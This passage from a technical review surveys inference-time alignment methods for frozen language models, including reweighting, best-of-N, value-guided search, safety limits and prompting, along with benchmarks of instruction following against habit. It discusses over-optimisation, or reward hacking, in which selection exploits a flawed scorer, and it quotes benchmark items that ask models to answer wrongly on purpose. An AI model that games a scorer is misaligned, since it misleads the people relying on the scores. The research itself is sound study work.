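Here p is the frozen model's probability, and Z makes the results add up to 1. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) traces the formula to work in information theory from the 1960s and 1970s. The formula gives the highest possible average utility for a given KL divergence from the frozen model, and β again sets the penalty for moving away from that model.

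Suppose a model has three possible outputs, and β is 0.5:

| Output | p | u | p × e^(u/β) | q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 2.22 | 0.62 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | 0.74 | 0.21 |

Reweighting raises the average utility from 0.4 to 0.83. B remains three times as likely as C because they are equally good and differ only in p. With β at 5, A would have a probability of 0.55, and with β at 0.1, its probability would fall below one in 10,000. Reweighting cannot raise the probability of an output that the model gives zero probability, however good the output is.

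Calculating Z exactly would mean scoring every possible text, so software has to work from samples. One method draws an output and keeps it with probability e^((u−1)/β), where 1 is the highest possible utility. Otherwise it discards the output and draws again. This reproduces q exactly, but Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, point out that it can take on the order of e^(1/β) draws, or about 22,000 when β is 0.1. Soft best-of-N instead draws a fixed number of outputs, n, and picks one with probability proportional to e^(u/β). As Wang and colleagues explain, the KL divergence between q and the resulting distribution shrinks at least as fast as 1/n.

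### Best-of-N selection

Ordinary best-of-N selection is simpler still:

1. Draw N complete outputs independently from the frozen model.
2. Score each output.
3. Return the one with the highest score.

Soft best-of-N does almost the same thing when β is close to zero. Best-of-N needs no access to the model's probabilities, so a company can use it with a commercial model that returns only text. The N drafts can run in parallel, which keeps the delay short, but the company pays for all of them and uses only one.

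### Guiding text before it is finished

Best-of-N completes every draft, even those that went wrong in the first few words. A value model lets a system intervene earlier because it scores unfinished text, estimating the utility of the final output if decoding continues in the same way.

Value-guided beam search is beam search with a different ranking rule. For each beam, the software takes the language model's most likely next tokens, adds each one to the text so far, and calculates

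score = (α/i) × log p(text so far | x) + (1 − α) × v(text so far, x),

where i is the number of tokens in the text so far and v is the value model's estimate. Dividing by i corrects for length. The candidates with the highest scores become the new beams.

The weight α sets how much the language model's probabilities count. Suppose the input is "My neighbour is", the software is choosing the first output token, and the value model estimates non-toxicity.

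| Next token | Probability | Value | Score, α = 0.75 | Score, α = 0.25 | Score, α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "useless" | 0.60 | 0.20 | **−0.33** | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| "noisy" | 0.20 | 0.70 | −1.03 | **0.12** | 0.68 |
| "retired" | 0.02 | 0.95 | −2.70 | −0.27 | **0.90** |

For example, the score of "noisy" at α = 0.25 is 0.25 × log 0.2 + 0.75 × 0.7 = 0.12. Each token has the highest score at one of the three settings. At the lowest setting, the value model's score almost entirely determines the choice, so any unlikely token that it overrates can win. A token that is not on the candidate list cannot win at any setting.

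Value-guided beam search looks only one token ahead. Monte Carlo tree search tries out longer continuations before it commits to a token. In a typical version, each trial has four steps:

1. Start from the text so far and follow a path through continuations from earlier trials. Prefer tokens with a high average value or a high probability, and tokens that few trials have used.
2. At the end of the path, add the most likely next tokens as new branches.
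3. Score the new partial text with the value model.
4. Update the average value of every token on the path.

After a fixed number of trials, the software chooses the token it has tried most often and starts again from there. Looking further ahead helps with phrases that begin harmlessly. Suppose the value model scores "full" at 0.8 and "busy" at 0.6. Further trials continue "full" with "of" and several crude endings, which score 0.3, 0.2 and 0.3. The average for "full" drops to 0.4, so the software tries "busy" more often in later trials.

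### A test with better and worse value models

Josifoski and colleagues tested both methods on translation and non-toxic text, using value models that ranged from nearly useless to nearly perfect. For toxicity, they trained a classifier and saved copies during training, with earlier copies making more mistakes. For translation, the value model combined BLEU scores against the correct reference and a randomly chosen wrong one, and they made it less accurate by giving more weight to the wrong one. They tuned each method's settings separately for each value model, using 80 examples.

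Both methods did at least as well as ordinary beam search even when the value model was random, because they could be tuned to ignore it. In translation, for example, the tuned α was 0.01 with the best value model and 0.75 with the worst. Both methods beat beam search once the value model was somewhat informative. Guided beam search mostly beat tree search, and with accurate value models it found almost perfect outputs, while tree search levelled off.

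Guided beam search also took less compute than tree search, using 29 to 32 GPU hours on the toxicity task compared with 96 to 125. This was partly because tree search called the language model 50 times per token instead of 5. Ordinary beam search took only 3.5 GPU hours, on older chips.

The toxicity result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the value models that guided the search were trained with the same procedure as the public toxicity classifier that graded the text. The models and the classifier probably share many mistakes. If both rate a veiled threat as harmless, guided search can choose the threat and still receive a high grade. The comparison between the two search methods is more convincing, since both had the same advantage. In translation, the best value model used the reference translation, which no working system would have.

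Toxicity may also be an unusually easy case for a value model, because a crude word is visible as soon as it appears, while the helpfulness of an answer can depend on its last sentence. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, compared three methods that guide a model token by token. ARGS scores unfinished responses with a reward model trained only on complete ones. PARGS trains on unfinished responses but gives each one the same label as the full response. Both produced unhelpful text. CD-Q, which learns to predict the reward of the finished response, did best, but it was still less helpful than the same model without guidance by one of the two sets of automatic ratings.

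Josifoski and colleagues suggest tree search with many simulated completions for tasks such as protein design, where the final structure is hard to predict from a partial sequence, though this takes more computation.

### Coverage

Selection can only choose from what the model produces, so it depends on coverage, the probability that the frozen model gives to outputs that are good under the new objective. If each draw is acceptable with probability c, the chance that N draws include at least one acceptable output is

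1 − (1 − c)^N.

If half of all outputs are acceptable, 5 draws are enough for a 95% chance of getting at least one acceptable output (they give about 97%). If one in a thousand is acceptable, it takes 2,995 draws. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) uses the simpler formula (1/c) × log(1/ε), where c is the fraction of outputs that are acceptable and ε is the tolerable chance of failure. This slightly overestimates the number needed, giving 6 draws in the first case and 2,996 in the second.

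Training for an old objective can make a model less likely to sample outputs that are good under a new one. In the medicine-dose example, preference training under the old rules raised the share of answers that state an exact dose from 50% to about 80%. Under the new rules, the best of five draws would have averaged a utility of 0.85 before that training, but it averages 0.59 afterwards. Even the best of 20 draws then averages only 0.83.

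Huang and colleagues measure coverage with a coefficient C, which compares the frozen model with a better distribution π\* that serves as the target:

C = average of π\*(y|x) / p(y|x), for outputs y drawn from π\*.

Despite the name, a high coefficient means poor coverage. If the target contains only the frozen model's acceptable outputs, in their original proportions, C is 1/c, so it is 2 when half of the outputs are acceptable and 1,000 when one in a thousand is.

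Poor coverage lengthens the search and also makes the scorer's errors more harmful. Let ε² now be the scorer's average squared error on outputs from the frozen model. Huang and colleagues prove that for any selection method and any C of at least 16, there are cases in which the average utility falls short of the target by at least

¼ × √(C × ε²),

however many outputs the method draws. If ε is 0.02, this loss is 0.02 when C is 16 and 0.16 when C is 1,000.

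The loss grows because a small average error can hide large errors on rare outputs. Suppose a scorer is wrong by 0.6 about an output that appears once in a thousand draws, and exactly right about everything else. Its ε is only 0.019. After a large change in standards, the outputs a company now wants may be rare ones, and a scorer that looks accurate on the model's usual outputs may be unreliable on them. The bound describes the worst case, so a particular scorer may do better.

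### Over-optimisation

A scorer's rare errors start to matter when the software draws enough outputs that one of them is likely to be misrated. Suppose half of a model's outputs have a true utility of 0.9 and nearly all the others 0.3, and the scorer rates all of these correctly. The remaining one in a thousand is worthless, but the scorer gives it 1.0.

| N | Average score of the chosen output | Average true utility |
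|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 100 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| 1,000 | 0.96 | 0.33 |

The score keeps rising with more draws, but with 1,000 draws there is a 63% chance that the worthless output appears and is chosen. Researchers call this over-optimisation or reward hacking.

Huang and colleagues show that the problem is general. Leaving out constants and a logarithm, their upper bound on the loss from best-of-N is

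C/N + √(N × ε²).

As N grows, the first term falls because a good output is more likely to appear, but the second rises because a serious scoring error is also more likely. If C is 10 and ε is 0.01, the sum is 0.20 at N = 100 and 0.33 at N = 1,000. At N = 10,000 it is 1.0, which guarantees nothing if utilities lie between 0 and 1. The researchers also construct cases in which the actual loss grows with √N.

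Their experiments suggest that the quality of the scorer matters a great deal. For each question on a school mathematics test, they drew 8,192 answers from Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model. Choosing among these answers with the smallest of four reward models lowered accuracy by 5.6% compared with Phi-3-Mini's ordinary answers, while choosing with the largest raised it by 13.1%.

Their remedy, InferenceTimePessimism, replaces the exponential in the reweighted distribution with a straight line. With u now standing for the scorer's estimate, the probability of an output is

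p(y|x) × max(0, (u − λ)/β),

where λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. For outputs A, B and C, with β at 0.5, λ is −0.1 and the probabilities are 0.12, 0.66 and 0.22, much the same as before. The two formulas differ more when β is low. With scores between 0 and 1 and β at 0.1, the exponential can favour one output over another by a factor of 22,000. The straight line can never raise an output's probability to more than 11 times its original value, so the worthless output in the example would appear at most about 1% of the time.

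The software uses N draws to estimate λ, then goes through the outputs and randomly accepts or rejects each one, with higher-scoring outputs more likely to be accepted. Drawing more outputs makes the approximation more accurate without making the selection more extreme. For any fixed β, performance therefore does not fall below a certain level as N grows.

This method raised accuracy by 0.9% with the smallest reward model, where best-of-N had lowered it, and by 12.4% with the largest, slightly less than best-of-N did. Many of the differences between the methods were not statistically significant. The best β depends on C and ε, which a company usually does not know.

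### When best-of-N is optimal after all

Adam Block, who worked on that paper, has since defended best-of-N in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026), which judges it by win rate instead of average utility. The win rate is how often the selected output is truly better than an ordinary output from the frozen model, with a tie counting as half a win. Sriraman and Block similarly measure the scorer's error by how often it ranks a pair of ordinary outputs wrongly. Reward models usually learn from comparisons of this kind.

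By these measures, best-of-N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor when N is well chosen. The earlier analysis had found it close to optimal under the same condition when an output is simply right or wrong.

The two papers are consistent, because a win rate doesn't measure how much worse the losing output is. Suppose an assistant's selected answer is slightly better than an ordinary one 99 times out of 100, and the other time it recommends a dangerous dose. Its win rate is 99%, but its average utility may be terrible. Best-of-N seems a sensible default for a company whose new rule is pass or fail, or that mainly wants answers its users prefer. If some failures are far worse than others, the company should care about average utility, and the earlier warning applies.

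Sriraman and Block agree that best-of-N over-optimises when N is too large. They propose returning an output at random from the top 1/M of the draws. In the example with the worthless output, choosing at random from the top 100 of 1,000 draws would return it about 1% of the time instead of 63%, and the average true utility would be 0.89 instead of 0.33. Choosing from the top 1,000 of 10,000 would give the same result, so extra draws do no harm. The company still has to choose M, and a very high M brings the problem back.

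### Toxicity scorers and text about minorities

An early study of toxicity reduction, *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021), found errors that fell mainly on particular groups. The study removed toxic documents from the training data, filtered the outputs with a classifier, and steered generation toward less toxic text. The first measure requires retraining, so this was not purely a test of frozen models. On prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts*, the three measures together reduced measured toxicity by a factor of 6 for toxic prompts and 17 for non-toxic ones, compared with the best earlier result. Human raters confirmed that the text had become less toxic on average.

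But the scores became unreliable for the texts that remained. Among texts that still scored above 0.75 on Perspective API, the average score stayed around 0.85 as the measures became stronger, while the average human rating fell to nearly zero. Most of these texts were false alarms. For one model, 30.2% of them contained the word "gay".

The models also became worse at predicting text by and about some groups. Their loss increased more on African-American English than on White-aligned English, more on text about women than about men, and more on text about Hispanic Americans than about other ethnic groups.

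Choosing the highest-scoring output can turn a small bias in the scorer into almost complete exclusion of some content. Suppose 20% of a model's harmless continuations mention that someone is gay, and the scorer gives harmless text 0.95 but subtracts 0.1 for the mention. Best-of-20 would return a continuation with the mention only if all 20 draws contained it, which practically never happens. Under the reweighted distribution with β at 0.5, the share of continuations with the mention would fall only from 20% to 17%. A company that only needs acceptable text could also choose at random among all outputs that score above 0.8, and the bias would have no effect.

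Classifiers and language models have changed since 2021, so the figures may no longer hold. A company can test its scorer by comparing the scores it gives to harmless sentences that differ only in the group they mention.

### Adding a safety limit

A new standard often keeps the old aim and adds a limit, such as being as helpful as possible without exceeding a certain level of harm. Chittepu and colleagues propose a method for this called Lagrangian Reward Augmentation, or LARA. It uses one scorer for helpfulness, the reward r, and another for harm, the cost c:

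score = r − λ × c.

Suppose one answer has a reward of 0.9 and a cost of 0.4, and another has a reward of 0.6 and no cost. The first scores higher if λ is below 0.75, and the second scores higher if λ is above 0.75.

LARA calculates λ from the limit, so nobody has to guess it. For a small set of prompts, the software draws several answers from the frozen model, reweights them by e^((r − λc)/β) and calculates their average cost. It raises λ if the average cost is over the limit and lowers λ if it is under. A higher λ never increases the average cost, so a simple search finds the right value. If the company later tightens the limit, it can repeat the search with the stored scores.

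In tests on Llama 3.2 3B, the method selected a λ of 0.6. Lower values violated the limit, and higher ones reduced helpfulness more than necessary. On 1,024 test prompts, best-of-N with this score did better than the other frozen-model methods. It was also more helpful than SafeDPO, which trains the model further, and about as harmless. Safe-RLHF, which also trains the model further, had the best overall balance.

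These comparisons used automatic scorers from the group that created the preference dataset the researchers had trained their own scorers on, so the similarity between the scorers that choose answers and those that grade them is a concern here too. A second judge, GPT-4o-mini, gave the best-of-N answers almost the same ratings whether λ was 0, 0.6 or 2. The researchers think GPT-4o-mini merges helpfulness and harmlessness into a single impression of quality, because its ratings of the two had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the other scorers. This is plausible, but the penalty may also have changed the answers less than the first scorers' ratings indicated. Human ratings would help to settle the question.

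The limit applies only to the average cost. A company could stay within it while a few of its answers did serious harm.

### Several objectives at once

*Swiss-Knife* (Karmakar, Parvatikar and colleagues, 2026) uses separate scorers for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Each scorer is a small set of extra weights, trained on preferences, that the software can attach to or remove from the frozen model. A smaller model drafts seven candidates for the next step of a response, and the three scorers rate them. The software then compares the candidates in pairs and picks one at random, giving better candidates a higher chance.

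Before combining the ratings, the software puts them on a common scale. Otherwise, the scorer whose ratings vary most would dominate. The honesty ratings varied less than a sixth as much as the harmlessness ratings, so at equal weights honesty would have had about 9% of the influence instead of a third. On 60 prompts, removing the common scale lowered the overall result from 0.741 to 0.524. (This figure is the harmonic mean of quality, safety and honesty, as rated by another language model.)

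On the full set of 120 prompts, Swiss-Knife scored 0.797, compared with 0.750 for the frozen model alone and 0.742 for best-of-N. It also refused slightly fewer requests than the frozen model. Swapping a scorer took 0.05 milliseconds, but text generation slowed from 24.5 to 2.13 tokens per second.

The weights on the three objectives had little effect. Putting all the weight on honesty produced an honesty score of 0.649, lower than the 0.694 from two mixed settings. Across all settings, the overall result varied by 0.028, about as much as it did for the frozen model, which ignores the weights. A company could add or remove an objective quickly but could not count on precise control over the balance. The 0.05 milliseconds excludes the time to train a scorer for an objective that does not have one yet.

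### When the scorer has to be learned

When the standard for a good output changes, a company may have no scorer for the new objective. It can try to combine the scorers it already has and learn only how much weight to give each one. Wang and colleagues do this with 200 labelled examples, adjusting the weights to increase the true utility of the selected outputs.

A scorer's weight can also become negative. In a multiple-choice test with an artificial scorer, this happened when the scorer was right less than about 40% of the time, because its approval then signalled a wrong answer. In principle, a company could also give an outdated scorer a negative weight. If a scorer for the old medical rules favours exact doses, a negative weight would penalise them. It would also favour answers that were bad under both sets of rules, so the company would need a second scorer to catch those.

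The researchers also combined scores from four small language models on school mathematics problems, using the probability each model gave to an answer as its score. When Gemma 3 1B wrote the answers, accuracy rose from 43.7% to 62.8%, compared with 59.4% for the best version of best-of-N. However, most of the weight went to Phi-3.5-mini, which reached 81.5% without any selection, so it would have been better to let that model answer the questions. When it did, the learned weights gave no advantage over best-of-N (84.3% against 84.5%).

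If the existing scorers don't help, the company has to learn the new rule from labels. Hanneke and colleagues study when this is possible in principle. In their setting, the learner receives several of the frozen model's outputs for each training prompt, each labeled as acceptable or not, and then has to pick an acceptable output for new prompts. They assume that the labels contain no errors, that the true rule belongs to a known class of rules, and that the frozen model always has some minimum chance of producing an acceptable output.

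They prove that a finite number of labels is enough exactly when the class of rules has a finite "alignment dimension". To find the dimension, take d pairs of outputs, where both outputs in a pair answer the same prompt. If exactly one output in each pair is acceptable, there are 2^d possible combinations of acceptable outputs. The dimension is at least d if every combination fits some rule in the class.

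For example, suppose the company knows that acceptable answers are those scoring below some cut-off on a toxicity classifier, but doesn't know the cut-off. No rule of this kind accepts the more toxic of two answers and rejects the less toxic one, so the dimension is 0. The company can return the answer with the lowest toxicity score without learning the cut-off, although a filter that blocks finished outputs would need it. If the rule sets either a maximum or a minimum length, and the company doesn't know which, the dimension is 1, because one labelled pair of answers with different lengths is enough to tell. If there are infinitely many prompts, and any answer to any of them could be acceptable regardless of the others, the dimension is infinite, and labels on old prompts provide no information about new ones.

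A written policy should help by narrowing the class of possible rules before anyone labels an output. The assumption of error-free labels is harder to meet because people judge inconsistently, as the kidney study showed. A company would therefore probably need several labels for each output.

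## Stating the new objective in the prompt

A company can describe its new standard in the prompt instead of selecting among outputs that the frozen model has already produced. The added text, c, changes the model's probabilities before decoding begins, so the model generates from p(y|x, c) instead of p(y|x). The weights stay the same, and the main overhead is the time needed to process a longer input.

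### How added text changes the probabilities

Suppose a model had learned exactly how instructions and replies occur together in text. The rules of probability would then give

p(y|x, c) = p(y|x) × p(c|x, y) / p(c|x).

The term p(c|x, y) is the probability of the added text c given x and the reply y. The formula has the same form as the reweighted distribution used in selection, but the model's associations replace the scorer. Real models only approximate this formula, and post-training is designed to strengthen the link between an instruction and the replies that satisfy it.

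Suppose one in a thousand of a model's replies to some input is acceptable, and the words "a polite reply" are 100 times as likely to accompany a given acceptable reply as a given unacceptable one. Adding those words to the prompt raises the share of acceptable replies from 0.1% to about 9%. A 95% chance of drawing at least one acceptable reply then takes 32 draws instead of 2,995, so a prompt can make best-of-N sampling practical where it wasn't before. The added words don't help if the model doesn't associate them with the desired replies, as with "Follow our March policy" when the policy is in neither the training data nor the prompt.

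Josifoski and colleagues think prompting has a further advantage over selection because a good prompt changes the model's internal representations from the start. Selection leaves them unchanged, so unwanted text continues to influence the model from one token to the next. This is plausible, but they did not measure it. They also think prompting works only for large general-purpose models.

The added text can be a plain instruction, such as "Do not state exact doses". It can also contain worked examples, which are inputs paired with good outputs. The examples can include written-out reasoning, so that the model writes its own reasoning before it answers. (Researchers call these methods zero-shot, few-shot and chain-of-thought prompting.)

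Reasoning helps because each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next. If r is a piece of reasoning and a is an answer, the probability of the answer is

p(a|x) = sum over all r of p(r|x) × p(a|x, r).

Suppose a model is asked whether "Jack Eichel dunked the ball" is plausible, and when it answers directly, it gives "no" a probability of 0.5. If it first writes that Eichel plays ice hockey and that dunking belongs to basketball, the probability of "no" might rise to 0.97. If it writes this reasoning 85% of the time, and otherwise writes something that leaves the probability at 0.5, it will answer "no" about 90% of the time.

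### The sports experiment

Josifoski and colleagues tested all three kinds of prompt on this task with MT-NLG, a base model with 530 billion parameters. Value-guided search would have required too much compute on a model of that size.

| Prompt | Correct answers | Average log-likelihood of outputs | Correlation of likelihood with correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 38.9% | −2.472 | 0.09 |
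| With worked examples | 57.3% | −0.17 | 0.07 |
| With worked examples and reasoning | 83% | −0.067 | 0.11 |

The researchers conclude that effective prompting puts the model in a state where likelihood is well aligned with utility. Their results support this only in part. Greedy search found many more good outputs once the prompt included reasoning, but likelihood was still only weakly correlated with correctness. The correlation of 0.11 means that likelihood accounts for about 1% of the variation in correctness, hardly more than the 0.8% when the prompt contained only the question. Even with reasoning, an operator could not have used likelihood to tell which answers were wrong.

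The correlation is low partly because nearly all outputs have a high likelihood, which leaves little variation to correlate with correctness. But the high likelihood is weak evidence of alignment, because a model that has just read several examples with the same wording will assign the next word a higher probability whether or not the answer is right.

The 38.9% accuracy is below the roughly 50% expected from guessing on a yes-or-no question because the researchers could not extract an answer from 24.9% of the outputs to the bare question and counted them all as wrong. Among the readable outputs, about 52% (38.9/75.1) were correct. If the worked examples made every output readable, about 13 of the 18 points they added came from getting the model to give a readable answer, and only about 5 from better judgments.

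The two improvements therefore seem to have different causes. The worked examples mostly corrected utility drift, by getting a text predictor to act as a judge. The reasoning added another 26 points, probably by helping the model combine facts it had already learned about athletes and sports. This gain in ability would have been just as useful if the objective had never changed.

### Examples that contradict the usual meaning of a label

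Nothing in MT-NLG's training discouraged correct answers about sport, but a company that revises its standard may need behavior that training did discourage. Researchers have tested an extreme case of this by reversing the meaning of labels.

*Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (Wei, Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2023) gave models 16 worked examples of each class, such as positive and negative film reviews, with all the labels swapped. The researchers scored the answers to new items against the ordinary labels, so a model that followed the examples would do worse than guessing. A model that scored 90% when given normally labelled examples would score 10% if it reversed every answer.

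OpenAI's text-davinci-002 came fairly close, falling from 90.3% to 22.5%. Smaller models barely changed their answers, and the original GPT-3 models fell no further than the level of guessing. Google's PaLM, a base model, fell to 31% at its lowest. Its instruction-tuned version, Flan-PaLM, never fell below guessing at any size, so instruction tuning had made the model worse at following these examples.

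The instruction-tuned model could still learn from examples. When the researchers replaced the labels with meaningless words such as "foo" and "bar", Flan-PaLM did better than PaLM. Instruction tuning seems to have strengthened the model's reliance on the ordinary meanings of words like "positive" more than its ability to learn new meanings. A company that redefines "toxic" might therefore do better to invent a new label than to give the old one a new meaning.

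A follow-up, *Symbol Tuning Improves In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Wei, Hou and colleagues, 2023), trained Flan-PaLM further on examples from 22 datasets, with the labels replaced by arbitrary numbers, words or strings of letters. Although this training included no reversed labels, the share of answers that followed reversed labels rose by 26.5 points in the smallest model and 34.0 in the largest. These gains roughly offset the loss from instruction tuning, but the models' average accuracy on reversed labels was still not significantly better than guessing. Symbol tuning also lowered the smallest model's accuracy on ordinary labels by 6 to 7 points. Because it changes the weights, a company that wants to keep its model frozen cannot use it.

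*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) repeated the test on eight open models with 1 to 12 billion weights and concluded that small models cannot flip their labels. Its main evidence is a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero in every condition. However, this rate counts answers that match both the true label and the reversed one. The two labels always differ, so no answer can match both, and the rate would be zero even for a model that followed the examples perfectly.

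In the same paper, models followed reversed labels only part of the time. After eight reversed examples, the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B gave the reversed label to 52.6% of film reviews in one dataset. The base version did so for 62.6%, which fits the earlier finding about instruction tuning. Gemma 3 4B did so for only 18.4%. The base Llama model's accuracy on the original labels was 83.4% after two reversed examples, 66.4% after four and 37.4% after eight, and it might have fallen further with as many examples as the 2023 study used.

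These experiments may also underestimate what a prompt can do, because nobody told the models that the labels had changed. Krishna Kumar's prompts still began with an ordinary instruction to classify each review as positive or negative, which contradicted the examples that followed. A person given the same prompt might reasonably assume the examples were mislabeled.

### Instructions that reverse a familiar task

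Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, removed this ambiguity by stating the reversal outright. They gave instruction-tuned Qwen3.5 models the same inputs twice, once with an ordinary instruction and once with one that asked for a different output:

- For multiple-choice questions, the model had to choose an incorrect option.
- For reviews and other short texts, it had to give the opposite of the true sentiment.
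- For arithmetic problems, it had to return twice the correct answer.

Each instruction came in three wordings. One multiple-choice wording was "Intentionally select an incorrect option for the question." Another was to work out which option was correct and then not select it. The models had reasoning switched off, so they could not write anything before answering.

This design closely matches utility drift, since only the standard changes. The researchers' main measure is the instruction-following failure rate:

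failure rate = items answered the old way under both instructions / items answered correctly under the ordinary instruction.

If a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and still picks the correct option for 27 of those 90 when told not to, its failure rate is 30%. The rate excludes the other ten questions because a model that can't find the correct answer will avoid it by accident. On MultiArith, a set of 180 arithmetic problems, the model with 2 billion weights could solve only 5.9% of the problems. When told to double the answer, it returned the original only 3.7% of the time, but this is weak evidence that it followed the instruction, since it could rarely find the original answer.

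The table gives the failure rate for five of the nine datasets, averaged over the three wordings.

| Dataset | 0.8 billion weights | 2 billion | 4 billion | 9 billion | 27 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RACE-Middle (reading comprehension) | 95.7% | 98.0% | 80.7% | 25.1% | 4.2% |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 79.8% | 92.1% | 36.1% | 20.1% | 0.5% |
| Rotten Tomatoes (film reviews) | 93.6% | 84.1% | 36.8% | 49.9% | 8.6% |
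| FinancialPhraseBank (financial news) | 97.7% | 94.1% | 32.5% | 57.3% | 2.4% |
| MultiArith (arithmetic) | 60.7% | 21.5% | 19.9% | 5.2% | 17.7% |

On the reading test, the smallest model answered 70% of the questions correctly but almost never gave a wrong answer when asked for one. The largest model gave a wrong answer nearly every time it was asked. Ordinary accuracy rose much less, from 70% to 95%, so an operator who looked only at that would have missed most of the difference.

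The improvement with size was uneven. On both sentiment datasets in the table, the model with 9 billion weights failed more often than the one with 4 billion. Much of this depended on how the rule was worded. For financial news, the larger model's failure rate averaged 57% across the three wordings, with a standard deviation of 47 points. A spread that large is possible only if the model ignored one wording on fewer than 7% of the items and another on more than 80%. A company using a model of this size could therefore find that the model almost always follows a rule or usually ignores it, depending on the phrasing.

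MultiArith is the clearest exception at the largest size. Between 9 and 27 billion weights, the failure rate rose from 5.2% to 17.7%, even though ordinary accuracy rose from 78% to 97%. The researchers suggest that the largest model sometimes reverts to the familiar task. The arithmetic results are harder to interpret than the others because the measure counts any number other than the original answer as a success. If the smaller model miscalculated double 12 as 22, that would count as following the instruction, so some of its apparent successes may be arithmetic errors.

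The study covers one family of models, and its reversed instructions are unusually explicit. "Choose an incorrect option" clearly rules out the usual answer. A company's new rule is more likely to resemble the old one. For instance, it might allow a model to give the usual range of doses but not an exact dose. A model could then follow the old rule without any obvious conflict with the new wording.

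### Eight kinds of prompt that go against habit

Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse IFEval*, tested a wider range of cases on larger models. They listed the habits that models learn from the way people write example answers for instruction tuning, then wrote prompts that require the opposite. The benchmark has 1,012 prompts of eight kinds, half in English and half in Chinese. Other language models grade the responses, and after some adjustment they agreed with human experts 98% of the time.

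The table shows English scores for Claude 4 Opus with reasoning and for two versions of Qwen3-235B.

| What a good response must do | Claude 4 Opus | Qwen3, reasoning | Qwen3, non-reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point out that a question is flawed | 29.6 | 5.9 | 34.8 |
| Include a set number of typing errors | 83.7 | 56.6 | 35.7 |
| Give code without comments | 80.1 | 79.7 | 85.4 |
| Cover many points without lists or paragraph breaks | 47.5 | 57.9 | 21.7 |
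| Answer some easy questions wrongly | 90.3 | 58.4 | 21.9 |
| Notice that a familiar-looking problem asks something else | 61.9 | 40.3 | 46.8 |
| Follow only the last of several changing instructions | 61.1 | 64.8 | 59.3 |
| Answer from a text that contradicts known facts | 85.2 | 68.5 | 51.9 |
| All prompts | 67.2 | 54.2 | 40.3 |

The reasoning version of Qwen3-235B scored 14 points higher overall than the non-reasoning version in English and 27 points higher in Chinese. The gain came mainly from prompts that openly ask for something unusual, such as wrong answers or an odd format. The researchers think reasoning lets a model reflect on what it learned in training instead of repeating the usual pattern.

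Reasoning made the results worse on flawed questions, both in the two languages and in a smaller pair of Qwen3 models. In one of these questions, a cup of water weighs 150 grams, and 100 grams after someone pours out two-thirds of the water. The four options for the weight of the empty cup are all between 25 and 55 grams. Claude 4 Opus correctly worked out 75 grams and noted that the question might contain a mistake, but chose 45 grams because the prompt seemed to require one of the options.

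The prompt contained no instruction to reject the options, so Claude had to infer the desired behaviour, and it chose an option out of habit. A company could add the sentence "If no option is correct, say so", but the benchmark does not test how much that would help.

The contrast between Claude's scores on open and implied requirements also does not hold for every model. GPT-4.1, Kimi K2 and the non-reasoning Qwen3 models did better on flawed questions than on giving deliberately wrong answers. Most of the reasoning models did better on the second task, but GPT-OSS-120B, also a reasoning model, scored 65.9 on flawed questions and 32.6 on deliberately wrong answers.

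Some of the failures have little to do with habit. One prompt asks for three sentences with one, two and three typing errors respectively. Claude made errors as asked but put the wrong number in one sentence, which looks like a counting mistake. The researchers compare the benchmark to an IQ test, whose puzzles don't come up in daily life, and do not claim that such prompts are useful in themselves.

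The models usually seemed able to produce a good response if they had enough attempts. When the researchers drew 32 responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest grade, four of the five models scored about 90 or more. These scores are an upper limit, because the same grader chose the responses and scored them. The result still suggests that a company could combine a prompt with best-of-N if it had an accurate scorer.

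### Results for newer models

Scores have risen since the benchmark appeared, but not dramatically. ByteDance Seed's *Seed1.8 Model Card* (2026) reports 80.6 for Gemini 3 Pro, 80.3 for Seed1.8, 78.9 for GPT-5 and 70.2 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The *Seed2.0 Model Card* (2026) reports 80.9 for Gemini 3 Flash and 77.1 for Seed2.0 Lite. ByteDance Seed helped create the benchmark, so its own models' scores deserve some caution.

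Differences of a few points between reports mean little. GPT-5 averaged 74.9 across the two languages in the original paper, four points below its score in the Seed1.8 report. In the Seed1.8 report, Gemini 3 Pro scored five points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro. The reports give only overall scores, so they do not show whether the newer models have improved on flawed questions. Developers may also have trained newer models on unusual instructions of this kind, which would raise the scores without making the models equally good at following a company's own new rule.

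Separate versions of a model can differ in more than whether they reason, so the effect of reasoning also needs a cleaner test. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) compares the same Qwen3 weights with reasoning switched on and off, using the 541 prompts of IFEval, whose requirements are ordinary. Reasoning helped in some cases and hurt in others.

### Rules that coding agents would not follow by default

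A deployed model usually has to follow many rules at once over a long task. *Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 60 realistic coding jobs, each with 25 to 35 rules. The rules appeared where a coding agent normally finds them, including the system prompt, the user's request, project files and tool descriptions.

An agent can comply with a rule by accident if the rule requires what it would have done anyway. To distinguish this from real compliance, the researchers reran tasks without the rule and observed the agents' usual behaviour. Where they had no usable observation, they judged by hand whether a rule went against the agent's usual behaviour.

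All 12 models did worse on the rules that went against habit. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, following 85.9% of all rules and 78.6% of those against habit. Across the models, the gap between the two rates ranged from 3.6 to 7.4 points and averaged 5.8.

These gaps understate the difference, because the rules against habit are part of the overall score. They make up about 52% of the verdicts. If that share holds for Claude Opus 4.7, it followed about 94% of the other rules:

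(85.9 − 0.52 × 78.6) / 0.48 ≈ 94.

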